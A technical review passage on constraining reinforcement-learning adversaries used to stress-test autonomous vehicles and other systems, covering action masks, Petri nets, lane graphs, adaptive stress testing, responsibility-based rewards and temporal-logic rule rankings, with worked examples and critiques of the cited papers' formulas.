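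The causal analysis gives each edge of the roadmap a confidence score between 0 and 1. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad treat transitions above a threshold $\tau_c$ as hard constraints and those below it as soft ones. A soft transition remains possible but triggers closer monitoring and sometimes a human decision. They give no value for the threshold, and their wording is somewhat ambiguous. The table shows the most natural reading, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.8.

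| Next step from "evidence gathering" | Confidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more logs | 0.95 | the agent may take it |
| Isolate the computer | 0.55 | possible, with monitoring and perhaps a human decision |
| Close the case as resolved | no edge | probability zero |

A doubtful step here takes up a person's time, which is a different kind of softness from that of a CMDP, where a violation reduces the agent's reward. The program also stops and asks a person when its two policies disagree strongly, or when a combined score for the clarity, evidence and certainty behind a decision falls too low.

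### Results on recorded network traffic

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal and attack traffic recorded from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. The task was to label each case as an attack or benign. For comparison, they tuned three published detectors on the same data. They averaged all results over three random seeds.

| System | Attacks detected | Benign cases flagged as attacks |
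|---|---|---|
| Three published detectors | 90.5% to 94.1% | 8.4% to 11.2% |
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the threat-seeking policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

Removing the causal model from C-MADF multiplied false alarms by 33 and hardly changed detection. But the model filters out implausible readings as well as shaping the roadmap, so the experiment doesn't show that the restriction on steps caused the drop in false alarms. Without the model, C-MADF also did far worse than ordinary detectors, which suggests that the rest of the system was built to rely on it.

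The labels test only the final verdict, not how often the roadmap blocked premature or useful steps. The published rates also imply that the data contain roughly six attacks for every benign case, which is unusual. If only one case in a thousand were an attack, about 19 in 20 of C-MADF's alarms would be false, even at a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

### Places, transitions and guards

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) trains an agent to schedule the work in a factory where machines break down and jobs arrive at random. It models the factory as a Petri net, a graph with two kinds of node. A place represents a condition, such as "machine idle", and holds tokens. A transition represents an event, such as "start drilling", and can fire only if each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes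 one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

Take an invented factory with a single drill and two jobs that need it.

| Event | Jobs waiting | Drill idle | Job in drill | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Start drilling" fires | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Finish drilling" fires | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first event, the "drill idle" place is empty and the second job can't start, so the net needs no separate rule against drilling two jobs at once.

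Tokens can also carry data, known as colours, such as the machine that a job needs. A guard is a yes-or-no condition on a transition. Here "start drilling" requires an idle drill and a waiting job whose colour matches the drill, so a job for the paint shop would not pass. A timed transition adds a delay. If drilling takes four minutes, "finish drilling" fires only after the token has spent four minutes in the machine.

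The agent controls only some transitions, and the net fires the rest automatically. In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics*, by Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues (2026), an agent with 15 jobs and two transport vehicles has 17 actions, one for each job or vehicle it can select. Before each choice, the program evaluates the guard of every action and uses the results as the action mask. A designer can add preconditions without redrawing the whole net, because a transition depends only on the places next to it. To model shared tools, Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues added a block for moving the tools and required the right tool to be at the machine before work could start.

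### The scheduler's mask and its penalty

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung distinguish two reasons why an action may be invalid. A breakdown comes from outside, so they see no benefit in teaching the agent to anticipate the mask. The scheduling rules are permanent, and an agent that had learned them would depend less on an external mask. For these they propose adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\lambda_{\text{inv}}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{inv}}(s)}\pi(a\mid s),$$

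where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{inv}}(s)$ contains the actions that the guards forbid. The sum is the total probability that the network gives to invalid actions. Unlike a penalty in the reward, it applies even if the agent never tries one.

If $P$ is that total, the slope of the loss with respect to an invalid action's logit is $\lambda_{\text{inv}}\,\pi(a\mid s)(1-P)$. If three actions are equally likely, one is invalid, and $\lambda_{\text{inv}}$ is 1, the slope is about 0.22. Once the invalid action's probability has fallen to 1%, the slope is only 0.01. The constraint stays soft because the slope shrinks as the action becomes rare. The loss also has to use the probabilities from before masking, since masking sets those of invalid actions to zero and leaves nothing to penalise. The loss might also suppress valid actions elsewhere, as a penalty in the reward can.

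Lassoued, Lier and Schwung report no results for this loss. Their experiment compares agents with and without the mask on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, over 5 million training steps. When the unmasked agent picked an invalid action, the program substituted a random valid one. The masked agent's reward rose steadily, while the unmasked agent's fluctuated and ended lower. They left out a reward penalty because it would have directly reduced the unmasked agent's score and shifted its learning towards the rules. The mask therefore did better than random substitution, but the experiment did not test whether the added loss could replace the mask.

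In a 2022 comparison by Huang and Ontañón, penalties in the reward worked much less well as the number of actions grew. *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses a Petri net, reports a milder result. Penalties for conflicts between agents raised the success rate early in training, but the agents eventually reached 100% success with every version of the reward.

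The masked scheduler did slightly better than simple rules such as "shortest job first". With breakdowns, it finished the larger problems in 3,002 time steps on average, compared with 3,023 for the best rule and 3,031 for the average of 12 rules. The rules chose from the same guarded list, so the difference measures how well the agent chose among valid actions, not the benefit of the guards.

### A lane graph as an illustration

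In this invented example, a road has a left and a right lane and three consecutive stretches, giving six positions: L1, L2 and L3 on the left, and R1, R2 and R3 on the right. Edges lead from each position to the positions a car may lawfully enter next. A solid line then separates the lanes between the first and second stretches.

| Position | Next positions without the line | Next positions with the line |
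|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, L2 | R2 |
| L1 | L2, R2 | L2 |
| R2 | R3, L3 | R3, L3 |
| L2 | L3, R3 | L3, R3 |

A red-team vehicle in R1 has to reach L3 to get in front of the automated vehicle. Without the line, it can go through L2 or R2. The line removes the edge from R1 to L2, so the vehicle must go through R2. If the marking is solid on the right and broken on the left, drivers in the left lane may cross it, so the graph loses the edge from R1 to L2 but keeps the one from L1 to R2.

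A graph can easily express order and preconditions. To require signalling before a lane change, the designer gives each position two nodes, one with the indicator off and one with it on, and allows lane changes only from the second. The agent would need an action for the indicator, which the red-team vehicles in Chen and colleagues' study lack. A graph can also enforce a minimum interval between lane changes, but it needs many more nodes. An interval of three seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, requires a counter with 31 values, so the six positions become $6\times2\times31=372$ nodes. A timed transition in a Petri net could impose the same delay without duplicating nodes.

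### Speed and distance

The edge from R2 to L3 is the same whether the automated vehicle is five metres behind or fifty. One inequality can state a safe-distance rule exactly, but putting the rule into the graph would require nodes that also record the cars' speeds and the gap between them. If the designer rounded both speeds to whole metres per second from 0 to 30 and the gap to whole metres from 0 to 100, each of the six positions would need $31\times31\times101=97{,}061$ nodes, for a total of more than half a million.

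The inequality fits better in a guard. The edge records that the lane change exists, and the guard checks whether the gap is large enough now. Hochuli and colleagues divide violations similarly in their program for drawing networks. Some violations follow from the structure of a step, and no choice of lengths or angles can repair them. These are rare, so the program rejects the step. Violations that depend on lengths and angles, especially crossing lines, are frequent, and rejecting every one would waste too many attempts, so the program learns to shift the chosen values towards the safe range. In driving, no choice of speed makes it legal to cross a solid line, but a slower or later lane change may restore a safe gap.

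Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine the masks. One permits an action only if both masks permit it. The other applies the second mask only where the first forbids nothing. If the lane graph came first, this second method would ignore the safe-distance rule beside every solid line, because the graph already forbids an action there. A red-team vehicle needs the method that always applies both masks, plus a fallback in case they together forbid every action.

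The guards should restrict only the red-team vehicle. A designer who copied the "machine idle" place from the factory might allow only one car per stretch of lane. If that rule also applied to the automated vehicle, rear-end collisions would be impossible in the model and the test could never find one.

### Surplus and missing edges

In the factory model, the Petri net is also the simulator, so events that the guards forbid cannot happen. A lane graph is separate from the road it describes and can be wrong. If the map omits the solid line, the graph wrongly keeps an edge from R1 to L2, which lets a red-team vehicle cut in illegally.

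Zhang, Goel and Ahmad prove that if the chance of taking a surplus edge is at most $\rho$ at every step, the expected number of such steps among $T$ is at most $\rho T$. The bound comes from simply adding up the chances, and it is weak for an adversary. In an eight-second test with ten decisions a second, a $\rho$ of 1% allows 0.8 illegal steps on average, so up to four runs in five could contain one, perhaps just before the crash. The value of $\rho$ also depends on the policy, because an agent rewarded for collisions may often take a wrong edge that ordinary drivers hardly ever use.

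A missing edge causes the opposite error. Suppose the map extends the solid line too far and deletes the edge from R2 to L3. The red-team vehicle never cuts in there, so the test can't reveal whether the automated vehicle reacts badly to a lawful cut-in. The log shows no crashes, just as it would if the automated vehicle handled the manoeuvre perfectly. The theorem doesn't protect against this error, because it covers only steps that the agent takes. Confidence scores don't help either, because only existing edges have them.

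C-MADF uses a learned causal model to build its roadmap, adding a step when the causes of the next state are accounted for. If the model misses a cause, the roadmap lacks a precondition and may allow a step too early. If the model includes a false cause, the roadmap gains a precondition that may block a legitimate step. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad acknowledge that their predefined list of investigation states also limits the program when an attack calls for an unfamiliar sequence. They propose adding new steps after analysts have confirmed them in real incidents.

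Testers could look for missing edges in a similar way, by replaying recorded traffic on the lane graph. When a driver makes a move that has no edge, either the driver broke a rule or the graph is wrong, and a person can check which. Doubtful edges need a different treatment from C-MADF's, because nobody can approve individual steps during training, and C-MADF trained each of its policies for 1.5 million steps. A tester could leave doubtful edges open, mark them, and review only the crashes in which the red-team vehicle used one. That might still be a large share of the crashes if these edges offer the easiest attacks.

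## Adversaries restrained by likelihood, blame and their own goals

A mask or a graph requires someone to write down which steps are legal. Other methods allow every step and use only the reward to discourage useless attacks. Their designers base the reward on how people usually move, who is to blame for a crash, or the adversarial driver's own goals, and the agent finds manoeuvres that fit.

### Searching for the most likely failure

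Adaptive stress testing (AST) comes from aviation, where Lee and colleagues used it in 2015 to find near-collisions that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system failed to prevent. The agent controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in sensor readings. It searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances, under the constraint that the sequence makes the tested system fail. Chen and colleagues' red team instead maximises disruption, with the rules as constraints.

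Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a reward that amounts to

$$R_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a failure occurs}\\ -L-k f(s_t) & \text{if time runs out without one}\\ \log P(a_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $P(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance under a model of normal behaviour, and $L$ is a large number. The optional term $k f(s_t)$ gives the agent feedback on how close it came to causing a failure, based for example on the final distance between car and pedestrian. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so without discounting, the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

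Suppose two runs both end in a crash after ten steps. If each of the pedestrian's moves has a probability of 0.5 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, the log-probabilities sum to −6.9 and −23. The first run is almost ten million times as likely, so it earns the agent a higher reward. But if $L$, the penalty for a run without a crash, is 10,000, the second run also earns far more than a run without a crash. Like the red team's penalty for not interfering, $L$ pushes the agent to attack, and likelihood only affects which of the successful attacks it favours.

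Finding the most likely failure also puts an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. The total risk can be much higher, because a thousand slightly less likely failures can add up. The limit holds only if the model of everyone in the scene is accurate and the search doesn't stop at a less likely failure.

### Who was to blame at the crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. The car under test approached a pedestrian crossing with a desired speed of 25 miles per hour (about 11 m/s). The agent controlled one or two pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. They replaced the log probability with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ measures how far a disturbance lies from the average one, in units of its usual spread. They set $L$ to 10,000 and added 1,000 for every metre between the car and the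 nearest pedestrian at the end.

The agent found a collision in each of three set-ups. In one, a pedestrian who started four metres from the middle of the lane kept walking, for a total reward of −1.7. Koren and colleagues blamed the car for this collision because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. They blamed the pedestrian for the other two, in which a pedestrian moved towards the car and the rewards were −62 and −52. They concluded that the search should count only collisions that the car was responsible for.

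The model of normal behaviour helps to explain these useless crashes. On average, its pedestrians hold their course regardless of traffic, so walking into a car carries no greater penalty than crossing an empty road. A model in which people look before they cross would make walking into a car improbable.

The choice of solver also affected which crashes were found. Monte Carlo tree search, which searches a branching tree of possible moves, found collisions with rewards of −131, −38 and −161 in the same three set-ups. Part of the gap came from small sensor errors that the tree search did not eliminate, but its rewards were still lower after Koren and colleagues set those errors to zero. A tester who had used only the tree search would have mistaken these less probable crashes for the most likely ones.

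Replacing log probability with $-\log(1+M)$ introduces its own bias, giving the agent a slight incentive to make one large disturbance where two smaller ones would be more likely. In the Gaussian model, log probability falls with $M^2/2$, so two successive disturbances of size 1 incur a total penalty of 1, while one of size 2 incurs a penalty of 2. With the substitute, the penalties are 1.39 and 1.10 respectively.

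### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in the reward

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, addressed the problem of blame with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua had proposed this set of formulas in 2017 to define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. For a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ travelling in the same direction, the safe longitudinal distance is

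$$d=\Big[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big]_+.$$

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$, assuming pessimistically that it accelerates at the maximum rate $a$. The third is its braking distance if it then brakes only as hard as the rules require, at $b_{\min}$. The last is the front car's braking distance if it brakes as hard as possible, at $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

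In one of Corso and colleagues' experiments, the rear car travels at 12.5 m/s, 17 metres behind a car at 11.1 m/s. The acceleration limit is 0.1 times gravity (0.98 m/s²), and the front car can brake at 0.7 times gravity (6.86 m/s²).

| Assumption about the rear car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Responds at once and brakes at 6.86 m/s² | 2.4 m |
| Responds after one second and brakes at 6.86 m/s² | 17.3 m |
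| Responds after one second and brakes at 3.92 m/s² | 27.2 m |

The 17-metre gap is ample with no response time but too short with a response time of one second. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, though they warn that industrial users need to choose these values carefully.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation becomes dangerous when both distances are too short. During the response time, the car may then accelerate towards the other road user at no more than $a$. After that, it must brake or steer away from the conflict at the required rate, depending on which distance became unsafe last. RSS counts any other response as improper. If a pedestrian walks into the front corner of a car that is braking hard, the car may still have behaved properly at every step.

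The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car behaved improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. A run without such a failure receives the large penalty, adjusted by the fraction of improper steps. As printed, the formula makes this penalty larger when the car behaves worse, which would steer the agent away from the failures it should find. In the accompanying explanation, improper behaviour counts as progress, so the plus or minus sign in the formula is probably a misprint.

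Corso and colleagues compared the two rewards by training an agent with each one on a single-pedestrian crossing. They drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each agent and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most collisions it did so for over a quarter of the time steps.

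Part of this improvement is expected, because RSS was used both to shape the reward and to judge the results. The figures also overstate how clearly blame can be assigned. In the example collision from the second agent, the car failed to stop because of sensor noise, which the agent controlled. The crash may mean that the planner trusts its sensors too much, or only that the agent could inject unrealistic errors. A tester can also apply RSS to collisions after they are found, without changing the reward.

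### Rewarding a different failure

To discourage repetition, the second addition gives the agent a larger reward for a failure whose path differs from those of the best failures found so far. Corso and colleagues measure dissimilarity by cutting each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments. Two parallel paths two metres apart thus have a dissimilarity of 2.

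They tried this with two cars and two pedestrians, using tree search to collect 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car gets too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures may indicate faults in the driving program, but 15 of the 25 still involved a pedestrian approaching the car. The dissimilarity term measures where people and cars went and does not account for blame. It would also reward a repeat of the same mistake ten metres further along the road. Corso and colleagues planned to combine it with the RSS reward but did not test the combination.

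In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extend AST to several adversarial ships that try to defeat another ship's collision-avoidance system. Their reward encourages interception but discourages abrupt changes of course. Because the agent cannot observe the simulator's full state, it uses a recurrent version of PPO, which retains information from earlier observations. They report that the trained agent remained effective against another version of the tested system.

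The idea of rewarding only useful collisions has spread beyond AST. Humeniuk and colleagues, for example, gave their adversary a bonus for valid crashes. They also replayed the trained adversary's moves from different starting positions and speeds, and found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary had found alone. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains its generator to produce collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided.

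### Adversarial cars with goals of their own

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach to the same problem. His adversarial cars have somewhere to go. Each receives a personal reward for driving sensibly and an adversarial reward when it helps to make the tested car fail:

$$r_i=r_i^{\text{personal}}+w\,r_i^{\text{adversarial}}.$$

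In the driving experiment, the personal reward depends on keeping to a path down the middle of the lane and arriving quickly, so a car that rams the tested car loses some of that reward. If $w$ is very large, the car rams anyway, and if $w$ is close to zero, it drives to its destination. Wachi doesn't state the value he used.

With several adversarial cars, a shared bonus would also reward those that did nothing to cause the failure. Wachi therefore repeats each failed run with fewer adversarial cars. If the tested car still fails with only one of them present, that adversarial car is a class 1 contributor. He then tests the remaining adversarial cars in pairs, and any pair that causes the failure belongs to class 2. With ten adversarial cars, testing singles and pairs takes up to 55 runs, and adding groups of three can raise the total to 175. He recommends stopping at small groups, since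 few accidents involve many cars.

The car that contributed most receives a total adversarial reward of 1, which the program spreads over the time steps in proportion to $e^{-\beta D}$, where $D$ is the car's distance from the tested car at that step. In Wachi's simpler test with moving particles, $\beta$ is 2, so a step at distance 0.5 gets about 2.7 times as much reward as one at distance 1. Other contributors are rewarded based on their own distances, and the reward shrinks by 10% for each higher class. Because failures are rare at first, the program stores failed and successful runs separately and draws a set share from each during training.

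The results below come from a driving simulator with one adversarial car. The tested car followed fixed rules for staying on its path and keeping its distance.

| Training of the adversarial car | Tested car fails | Adversarial car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the adversarial reward spread over steps | 42.3% | 1.8% |
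| The same with contributor identification | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| The same with separate storage of failures | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The pure attacker crashed in almost every run. With the complete method, the tested car failed in 78.1% of runs, and the adversarial car failed about as rarely as a non-adversarial driver. In one run, the tested car hit a rock although the adversarial car touched nothing. With two adversarial cars, the tested car's failure rate rose to 84.5%, and each adversarial car failed in under 4% of runs.

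Adding the two rewards together achieved little, so the timing of the reward mattered as much as its content. The jump from 42.3% to 65.6% is harder to explain, because with a single adversarial car the repeated run contains the same two cars as the original, and identifying contributors should make no difference. The repeat may have omitted the agent's random exploratory moves, or the jump may reflect variation between training runs, for which Wachi gives no figures.

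Contributing to a failure is also different from being to blame for it. If the tested car fails, an adversarial car counts as class 1 whether it braked lawfully or cut in dangerously. Wachi measures natural behaviour by the adversarial cars' own failure rate, so a reckless driver who forces others off the road without crashing would score well.

### A dial for hostility

A tester may want to start with mild opposition and increase it until the tested car fails. The 2025 study *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* presents ExamPPO, which lets the tester do this by changing an angle $\alpha$ that divides the reward between hostility and efficient driving. The network also receives $\alpha$ as an input, so one trained policy covers every setting.

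The hostile part of the reward has four terms. The adversarial car earns up to 1 point for slowing the tested car almost to a stop, 1 for braking harder than 1.5 m/s² within six metres of it, and 0.8 for sitting in its path within 15 metres. The fourth penalises the adversarial car for coming too close. A separate collision reward is −1 at the two gentlest settings and +1 at the others. All these figures are before further weighting.

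| Setting | Weight on hostility | Weight on efficiency | Reward for a collision | Collisions at an intersection | On a motorway | At a merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | +1 | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | +1 | 96% | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.16 | +1 | 98% | 80% | 16% |

These results are for a tested car that follows fixed rules. Collisions become common only after the reward for them turns positive, so the effect of changing the setting is partly abrupt. Raising the setting doesn't always increase collisions either, since the motorway rate fell from 20% to 12% before rising to 80%. A tester who reports that a car "passed level 3" would need to specify the road.

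The efficiency reward includes a penalty of 0.5 for driving slower than 1 m/s. At the highest setting, the efficiency reward's weight falls to 0.16, which reduces the penalty to about 0.08, far less than the rewards for blocking and for stopping the tested car. The adversarial car did almost stop in the tested car's path at the intersection.

ExamPPO has modest safeguards for feasible driving. The reward penalises leaving the road, and the adversarial car can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up, so it cannot swerve into its target. A right-of-way rule from RSS helps judge the tested car's decisions afterwards but doesn't restrict the adversary.

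*VP-AutoTest* (2025), another test platform, combines physical and virtual testing and makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car copes well. In one case, a car going straight sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to claim the right of way.

### Blending two trained models

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, adjust the adversary's behaviour through the network's weights. Their system, SAGE, starts from a model trained to predict how road users move. Given a recorded traffic scene, the model generates several possible future paths for one vehicle. A program compares the paths in pairs, and further training makes the model more likely to generate the better path in each pair.

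In these comparisons, a feasible path, which stays on the road and crosses no solid line, is always preferred to an infeasible one, however effective the infeasible path would be as an attack. Between two feasible paths, the one with the higher score is preferred, where the score is hostility minus a penalty for unrealistic driving. If seven of ten sampled paths are feasible, the first rule alone gives 21 pairs (7 × 3) to learn from.

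For a preferred path $\tau^w$ and a rejected path $\tau^l$, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l)}\Big]\Big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. At the start the two models agree, the argument of $\sigma$ is zero, and the pressure to separate the paths is half of $\beta$. When the argument reaches 5, the pressure has fallen below 1% of $\beta$. Infeasible paths therefore become rare without their probability ever reaching zero.

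Nie and colleagues train two such models, one that favours hostility and one that favours realism. To get a behaviour in between, they average the two networks' weights:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The blended model generates several paths, and the program picks the one that best matches the tester's preference. Both networks started from the same model and learned related tasks, so averaging them is less likely to produce nonsense than averaging two unrelated networks. In the experiments, blending the networks gave more realistic paths at a given level of hostility than blending their outputs.

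| Method | Attacks that succeeded against a replayed car | Against a trained driving policy | Line-crossing penalty against the replayed car |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, hostility weight 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.95 |
| SAGE, hostility weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.95 |
| SAGE, hostility weight 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.08 |
| CAT, an earlier method that selects from sampled paths | 94.9% | 30.3% | 9.08 |

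Against the trained policy, SAGE's most hostile version succeeded almost as often as CAT and broke the map rules far less. The replayed car repeats its recorded drive and cannot brake or swerve, so the first column measures how well the methods aim and is little evidence of how well a car can react. Nie and colleagues appear to have trained these three versions of SAGE separately, but their plots for blended models show a similarly smooth rise in collisions.

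They describe map compliance as a hard constraint, yet only about 90% of paths in their tests met it. Their tests did show that the order of preference matters, since feasibility collapsed when they removed the map rule, and a weighted penalty for breaking it did worse than the strict ranking. The check covers only the map, so a reckless cut-in across a broken line can pass. Map compliance would become a hard constraint if the program ran the same check when it picked the final path and rejected every path that failed.

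### What a single bad step costs

With these methods, designers don't have to foresee every illegal manoeuvre, and testers can adjust how hostile the adversary is, which a mask doesn't allow. But the designer still has to supply a model of ordinary pedestrians, a sensible personal goal or a collection of recorded drives. A mistake in any of these can be harder to spot than a missing rule. In the crossing example, a flaw in the pedestrian model becomes visible only when simulated pedestrians start walking into parked cars.

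None of these rewards rules out any particular step. In Corso and colleagues' version of AST, the agent loses 20 points for a disturbance 20 times its usual size and at least 10,000 for a run without a collision. It would therefore accept hundreds of such disturbances to cause one crash, although the bell-shaped model makes each of them about $e^{200}$ times less likely than an average one. Ordering penalties by the priority of the rules makes their sizes less arbitrary, but an agent can still accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward.

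Limiting the range of actions rules out the worst of these moves. Corso and colleagues limit each component of a pedestrian's acceleration to between −1 and 1, which the agent cannot exceed whatever the reward. A tester could extend this principle by adding an action mask to AST, so that the agent looks for the most likely failure among legal manoeuvres only. If it found none, that would be some evidence, though not proof, that the tested car can handle lawful traffic.

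## Adversarial cars bound by rules in temporal logic

None of those rewards encodes a traffic rule. A designer can also write each rule as a formula and have a program measure how well a drive complies with it. In *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues from the University of Southern California and the Toyota Research Institute wrote formulas for both the rules that bind the adversary and the requirement that the tested car must meet. The conference version, *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changed the reward, added generalisation theorems and relabelled some results.

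### One traffic rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a number, such as $v\le 30$ for a speed in metres per second. "And", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and temporal operators fix when they must hold. $\mathbf G$ means "always" and $\mathbf F$ means "at some point", each within a stated interval. A speed limit over a 20-second drive becomes

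$$\varphi=\mathbf G_{[0,20]}(v\le 30).$$

A formula is true or false of a given drive, and it also has a robustness value $\rho$, the margin by which it holds or fails. In the usual definition, the margin of $v\le 30$ at one moment is $30-v$. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, "at some point" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. The formula "always $v\le 30$" therefore has a robustness of 0.5 on a drive where the speed peaks at 29.5 m/s, and −1 on one where it peaks at 31 m/s, even for an instant.

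The margin makes it possible to search for failures step by step. Yamagata, Liu and colleagues, in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe robustness-guided falsification, in which a program varies a system's inputs to minimise the robustness of its specification. A negative value means the system has failed. A true-or-false result would be the same for a miss by two metres and a miss by twenty, so it couldn't guide the search towards the closer one.

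According to Qin and colleagues, earlier falsification programs restricted the inputs only to simple ranges. Their own task is to find adversary policies that produce a drive $s$ with

$$\rho(\varphi_i,s)>0\ \text{ for every rule }\varphi_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho(\psi,s)<0,$$

where $\psi$ is the tested car's specification.

### A penalty that follows the ranking of the rules

The 2019 reward uses fixed weights. The adversary receives $\lambda_g$ at each step for the tested car's failure and is penalised for each rule it has broken, more heavily for more important rules. The smallest penalty must exceed $N\lambda_g$, the most the adversary could receive in an episode of $N$ steps, so that it never gains by breaking a rule. In the cruise-control test, Qin and colleagues set $\lambda_g$ to 10 and the penalties to 100, which meets this condition only if an episode has fewer than ten steps.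 The printed formula also subtracts the penalty when a rule holds, although according to the explanation below it, the agent is penalised for violations.

The 2023 version replaces the weights with a single score at the end of the episode. With the sign corrected, it is

$$R_T=\begin{cases}\rho(\neg\psi,s) & \text{if every rule holds}\\ -M\rho_{\max} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho(\neg\psi,s)$ is the robustness of the tested car's failure, and the program limits all robustness values to the range from $-\rho_{\max}$ to $\rho_{\max}$. $M$ is the number of rules that rank no higher than the most important rule broken. The paper gives the penalty as $-M\rho_{\min}$ and defines $\rho_{\min}$ as $-\rho_{\max}$. The two minus signs cancel, so an adversary trained on the formula as printed would earn a larger reward for breaking a more important rule.

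Qin and colleagues say Responsibility-Sensitive Safety inspired the order of priority, but the paper they cite for it, by Censi and colleagues, proposed "rulebooks". These rank a car's obligations from avoiding collisions down to comfort and local custom.

In an invented example of how the score behaves, the adversary has three rules, in descending order of importance: never drive backwards, never run a red light, and never exceed the speed limit. The limit $\rho_{\max}$ is 5. The tested car must keep at least 4.7 metres between its front bumper and the adversary's, as in the 2023 cruise-control test. The robustness of its failure is then 4.7 minus the smallest distance during the run.

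| What happens in the run | $M$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All rules hold, smallest distance 4.6 m | none | 0.1 |
| All rules hold, smallest distance 8 m | none | −3.3 |
| All rules hold, smallest distance 30 m | none | −5 (−25.3 before the limit) |
| The adversary speeds | 1 | −5 |
| The adversary runs a red light, and perhaps speeds | 2 | −10 |
| The adversary drives backwards, whatever else it does | 3 | −15 |

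In the third and fourth rows, a lawful adversary that never comes within 9.7 metres of the tested car scores the same as one that speeds, so the reward does not favour the lawful run. An untrained adversary will often be in this position. A penalty of $-(M+1)\rho_{\max}$ would break the tie, with scores of −10, −15 and −20 for the three kinds of violation.

The ordering lemma in the 2023 version applies only to runs that break a rule. Of two such runs, the one whose most important violation ranks lower gets the higher score. This follows from the definition of $M$, and each step up in rank lowers the score by at least $\rho_{\max}$. The adversary therefore can't make up for driving backwards by respecting the speed limit.

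But by the same arithmetic, an adversary that has driven backwards has no reason to respect the speed limit, because its score is already −15. The penalty is also the same for exceeding the limit by 1 km/h as by 50, so slowing from far too fast to slightly too fast doesn't improve the adversary's score. Even driving at exactly the limit counts as a violation, since the reward requires a margin above zero.

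The lemma also ranks finished runs rather than policies, which matters if traffic is random. Suppose one adversary causes a lawful failure worth 0.1 in 90% of runs and drives backwards in the other 10%. Its average score is $0.09-1.5=-1.41$, well above the −5 of an adversary that always obeys the rules and stays far away. The theory in the 2023 version mostly assumes a deterministic simulation, where a policy can't produce such a mix of outcomes.

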